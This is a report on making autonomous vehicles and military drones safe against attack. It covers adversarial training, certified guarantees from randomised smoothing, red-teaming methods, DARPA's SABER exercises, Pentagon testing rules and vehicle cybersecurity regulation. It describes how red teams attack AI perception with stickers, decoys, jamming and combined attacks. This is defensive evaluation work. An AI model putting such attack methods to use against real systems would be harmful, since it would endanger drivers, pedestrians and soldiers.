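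Independent review, which defenders of safety cases usually offer as the remedy for this bias, helps only if reviewers have time, access to the raw evidence and the power to reject a safety case. Paying them the same whatever they conclude would also help. Another company was supposed to check the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the case without examining it properly.

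A second remedy is to record doubts in the safety case. Next to the claim that a car stays stopped for school buses, the people writing the case would list what could make the claim false, such as a hidden stop arm or a mistaken remote assistant, and what they have done about each. Unresolved doubts stay visible, so a customer would have had trouble overlooking the Nimrod's open hazards in such a document.

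Performance indicators may be the strongest of the three replies because they can reveal flaws in the safety argument that nobody thought to record as doubts. Waymo had something like this. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, and its engineers noticed the rising rate within weeks. But eight weeks passed between that first case and the end of the rollout, and the cars kept driving near schools throughout. A company could decide in advance how it will respond when an indicator passes a set limit. For example, if its cars illegally pass more than two school buses in a month, it could keep them off school routes at the start and end of the school day until it has shown that the repair works.

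## Testing and hardening against opponents

A safety performance indicator, such as the number of school buses a fleet has passed illegally, counts failures that have already happened. This works for accidents because they keep occurring at some rate. Against an opponent, a count of zero may only mean that nobody has attacked yet, so engineers have to look for possible attacks themselves or prove that they can't succeed.

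Any claim about a car's safety against attack depends on the opponent. For example, evidence could support the claim that someone who can cover a tenth of a stop sign with stickers, has no copy of the car's software and has a month to experiment will make the car miss the sign on no more than one approach in 100. If the software leaks, that claim no longer applies, even though the car has not changed. No evidence could show that nobody will ever fool the car with an altered stop sign.

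### Training on attacked inputs

The most direct way to harden a model is to attack it while it learns. Let *x* be a training picture, *y* its correct label and *δ* a small change to the picture. Ordinary training adjusts the model to keep its average loss on the unaltered pictures low. Adversarial training tries to keep a different average low:

average over all training pictures of the largest *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) for any allowed *δ*.

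"Allowed" often means that no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 levels out of 255, which people barely notice. The program can't check every possible *δ*, so it runs a short attack on each picture, perhaps ten small steps that each raise the loss. It then trains the model to label the altered picture correctly, and attacks the updated model in the next round. Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so adding ten of them makes training take about 11 times as much computing.

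The method also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a 2017 experiment, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT trained networks to sort small pictures into ten categories.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The two networks would make the same number of mistakes if opponents had altered about 16% of the pictures. Below that share, the hardened network makes more. Very few street signs have been altered by an opponent, so a hardened sign reader with these error rates would make more mistakes than an ordinary one on most days. It could still be the right choice if failures caused by attacks did far more harm than accidental ones.

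One explanation for the drop in accuracy is that networks rely partly on faint patterns that people don't see. These patterns help to predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse them, so a network that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

Hardening now reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures less than it used to. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same kind and 74% on attacked ones. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy on attacked pictures to about 90% at most. People would probably do no better, because some attacks alter a picture so much that its label no longer fits. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), by some of the same researchers, applied adversarial training to models that interpret images and text together. It reported about 20% better resistance on a large set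 of photographs than the best earlier hardened models, along with better recognition of ordinary images. But the comparison was with other hardened models, so it doesn't show that hardening no longer reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of change used in training. A network that has learned to ignore tiny brightness changes may still misread a sign with a large sticker on it. Similarly, Go programs trained against the ring trick kept losing to new versions of it. Three of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 also relied on training the model to resist attacks.

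### A guarantee with a radius

A model that has withstood every attack its makers tried may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing can rule that out, but only for small changes to the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*. The model labels all the copies, and the most common label wins. Let *p*ᴀ be the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*ʙ the chance that it gets the runner-up. Then no change to the original picture smaller than

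*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

*R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because moving the picture a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − *r*/*σ*) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ) + *r*/*σ*). At a distance of 0.5, the winner still has at least 91% and the runner-up at most 9%. At 1.16, both could have 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

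Nobody knows *p*ᴀ exactly, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which gave a guarantee with 99.9% confidence. Certifying every frame from a camera that takes 30 a second would need 3 million classifications a second. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection.

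Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised that to 71% in 2022 by first removing the noise with an image-generating model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each picture while keeping the guarantee valid. The 2025 NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues still names three main defences against altered inputs that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network directly.

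The radius of 1.16 in the example covers only small changes to a picture. It measures the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An opponent who changed them all equally could change each by only 0.003 within that radius, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker 20 pixels square that changes every value under it by half is a change of 17.3.

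Other methods give guarantees against stickers. *PatchCleanser* (2022) could guarantee a correct label for 62% of ImageNet photographs, whatever an opponent put in a single square covering 2% of the picture. This kind of attack is much closer to what someone could do to a road sign, but the guarantee doesn't cover a larger sticker or a second one.

Neither kind of guarantee helps against an inflatable decoy tank. A photograph of one differs from a photograph of an empty field by far more than any certified radius. The proof also shows only that similar pictures get the same label, which may be the wrong one. A model that labels the decoy a tank with high confidence could have a large certified radius around that mistake. Jamming a drone's satellite receiver changes no pixels, so the drone can lose track of its position while its image classifier remains stable.

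### Red teaming as a method

The best available evidence on decoys, jamming and combinations of attacks comes from people who try them. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites NIST's definition of a red team as a group with permission to imitate an opponent's attacks. The team aims to improve security by showing what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders.

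Suppose a city asks a red team to test a robotaxi before granting it a permit. The scope determines which parts the team may attack. A team that may only place objects along the street won't learn anything about the update server or the remote assistants' accounts. The threat model determines whom the team imitates, such as a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service.

It is harder to decide how much access the testing team should have. A team with a complete copy of the software may find attacks that no real opponent could develop, while a team without one may miss attacks that a patient opponent would find. A sensible approach is to start with full access and reduce it step by step. If the team fails even with full access, that is fairly strong evidence that the system can resist attack. If it succeeds, the later rounds show how much an opponent needs to know.

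An attack should count as successful only if it causes physical harm or a failed task, because a misread camera frame often has no effect on the car. The team also needs runs without an attack for comparison. If the car misses a sign on 5 of 50 approaches under attack and 2 of 50 without one, the difference could easily be luck.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the car may be robust or the team may have lacked skill, time or the right idea. If the team makes 60 independent attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three implies that attempts of that kind succeed no more than about 5% of the time. At a 5% success rate, an opponent who made 50 independent attempts would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The 5% limit also doesn't apply to attacks the team never thought of.

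A useful red-team report describes the time, expertise and access an attack required, as well as whether it worked. A city can learn much more from "Two specialists needed three weeks and a copy of the model" than from "vulnerable".

### SABER's ground vehicles and drones

DARPA funded an earlier programme on such attacks, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), from about 2020 to 2024. It concentrated on theory, defences and shared tools for evaluating them, including Armory, a free test platform.

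Its newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), starts from a gap in that research. Attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, because researchers have mostly tested them in simulation or under tight control. This lack of evidence does not show that the systems are safe, or that the attacks would work on a battlefield. The RAND desert test, where printed patterns stopped working above about 100 feet, is a good reason not to assume either.

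Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, set out its hypothesis to prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The hypothesis is that a red team combining physical, digital, cyber and electronic attacks, using the latest tools, can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. Attacks that might each do little alone could be combined. For example, an electronic attack might cut a drone's link to its pilot, so that the drone has to rely on a camera that the team can then mislead.

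In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model alone. His slides mark eight places where an opponent could interfere, from the environment where an army collects its training data to the link that carries sensor readings to the finished model.

DARPA planned the programme for 24 months. The first contract on public record, with BAE Systems, drew 51 bids and runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). If the exercises follow that contract, their dates would be roughly as follows.

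| Stage | Length | Dates, if on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | February to May 2026 |
| Self-driving ground vehicle | 9 months | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Small drone with rotors | 9 months | March to November 2027 |
| Writing up | 2 months | December 2027 to January 2028 |

The real schedule may be later, since Kitware (2026), the company developing the physical attacks, announced its own two-year contract only in May.

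Each exercise contains four experiments, each lasting at least a week. The ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed, and the drone has to complete reconnaissance or strike missions. The amount of information the red team gets varies between runs, from full access to what DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) calls "hidden-box". The red team has to deal with several sensors at once, and DARPA plans to examine how easily the attacks could be noticed.

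SABER scores the red team by

*R* = 1 / (*θ*₁*P* + *θ*₂*T* + *θ*₃*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the team slows it to 12, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2.

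DARPA wants *R* to rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% above its level in the first experiment. In the example, the team could pass the last target by halving its time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further. This would be a real gain because cheap attacks are more dangerous, but a single score doesn't show which kind of gain it was, so *P*, *T* and *C* would be more useful to a commander separately.

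The first experiment is also a weak baseline because it comes one month into the exercise, when DARPA expects little or nothing of the team. People who spend another eight months attacking the same vehicle will probably improve whatever tools they use. To test the hypothesis properly, DARPA would need a second team with the same time and access but without the new methods.

SABER deliberately limits its scope. Only effects on the AI count, so the team may hack in to corrupt a camera feed but gets no credit for simply shutting the vehicle down. SABER therefore can't settle RAND's objection that an enemy would usually choose something simpler. It also excludes language models and doesn't fund defences, although the team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers.

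DARPA has not published any results from the exercises. Participants need a secret clearance, and contractors need the agency's approval before they publish anything. The secrecy makes sense because a list of working attacks would help an enemy, but it also means the public may learn that the tests took place but not whether the vehicles did well.

### The Pentagon's rules and its testers

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get input from an operator. The original 2012 directive already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys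 as possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. For many autonomous weapons, it also requires a review by three senior officials before development and another before the weapon enters service. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

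Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing. This exemption would cover the typical AI-guided drone in Ukraine, but not one that chose its own target at a petrol station. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this exclusion is out of date, because software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system.

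The directive's 2023 wording is a safe guide only to the rules up to summer 2026, because the text may have changed since then. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgement.

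Yearly reviews are reasonable for a technology that changes this fast. Whether they make weapons safer depends on what the department changes and whether anyone has time to run the tests.

The department issued more detailed guidance in a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in a guidebook two months later on testing during development. But in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office, which judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, says the remaining staff each have more programmes, some in fields they don't know well. It warns in *Weapon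 Systems Testing* (2026) that the test office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staff shortage continues.

The gap is widest among weapons on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026. The armed services can still test the other 95 or so themselves, but a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to test it less strictly.

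Speed and testing don't have to conflict. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 GAO recommended that testers join programmes early and test repeatedly during development, and found that Pentagon policies did not fully reflect this. A weakness is usually cheaper to fix before the army has bought a thousand drones. But early testing requires more testers, and the independent testing office now has fewer than before.

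### Cybersecurity rules for vehicles

Carmakers have a more developed system for managing the risk of hacking than armies have for attacks on AI. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to manage a vehicle's cybersecurity from design to scrapping. Engineers list what an attacker might want to reach, work out the possible routes, and rate each by its feasibility and the harm it could do. The theft of a remote assistant's account, for example, would rate as far more harmful if assistants could steer the car than if they could only advise it. Engineers can rate feasibility by the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. This works much better for deliberate attacks than a failure rate per mile, because nobody can say how often a particular attack will occur.

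The standard is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 makes similar work compulsory in countries that apply it. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must first show the approval authority that it can find, assess and respond to cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and then show that it has done so for each vehicle type. Its certificate lasts at most three years, and it must report on attacks and its monitoring at least once a year. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 to prepare for the assessment.

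The regulation's list of threats includes tampered updates, attacks through the manufacturer's servers and false satellite navigation messages. These cover the Jeep hack and much of what could go wrong with a shared fleet. The list deals mainly with data, software and connections, so a manufacturer could probably satisfy it without testing how a car responds to an altered stop sign.

The United States doesn't apply Regulation No. 155, and NHTSA publishes only voluntary cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers. The Commerce Department issued a binding rule in January 2025 that bans certain connected-car and self-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with 2027 models. The rule addresses who supplied the software, so a car can comply and still be easy to hack.

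### When to test again

Last year's crash rate is still a fair guide if the car and the streets have hardly changed, but a red-team result can go out of date even then, because the opponent may have learned something new, for example from a newly published method or by capturing a working drone.

Testing on a fixed schedule is easy to budget for and hard to postpone without anyone noticing. It can also find attacks that defenders haven't noticed. But if tests are a year apart and a new attack appears at a random time, opponents can use it for six months on average before the next test. If an enemy changes its methods every four weeks, the results of an annual test are up to date for about 8% of the year.

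Testing after each change or new attack is quicker than testing on a schedule when somebody knows about the change or attack. Software releases and published attacks are obvious, but an attack that hides a vehicle may leave no sign. Suppose defenders notice half of all new attacks after a month and never notice the rest. If they test only in response to what they notice, the unnoticed attacks stay usable indefinitely. Adding a yearly test that finds those attacks would bring the average exposure down to about three and a half months, compared with six for the yearly test alone.

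So the two approaches make up for each other's limitations, but a company that updates its cars every few weeks couldn't afford a full red-team exercise for every release. It can instead store every attack that has ever worked and replay them all automatically against each new version. This catches old weaknesses that return but can't find new ones, for the same reason that a fixed list of attacks is a weak test of a defence. So skilled people still have to search for new weaknesses at set times and whenever a major change or a new kind of attack appears.

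Existing rules contain parts of both. Regulation No. 155 combines continuous monitoring with yearly reports and a certificate that expires. The Pentagon's 2023 directive relies more on events. It sensibly includes "expected adversarial countermeasures" among them, because these can require a new review of a weapon even when its design hasn't changed. The directive makes the research office, the independent test office and the armed services jointly responsible for noticing when a weapon needs more tests. For the roughly 95 fast-track programmes outside the test office's oversight in February, most of that work falls to the service buying the weapon.
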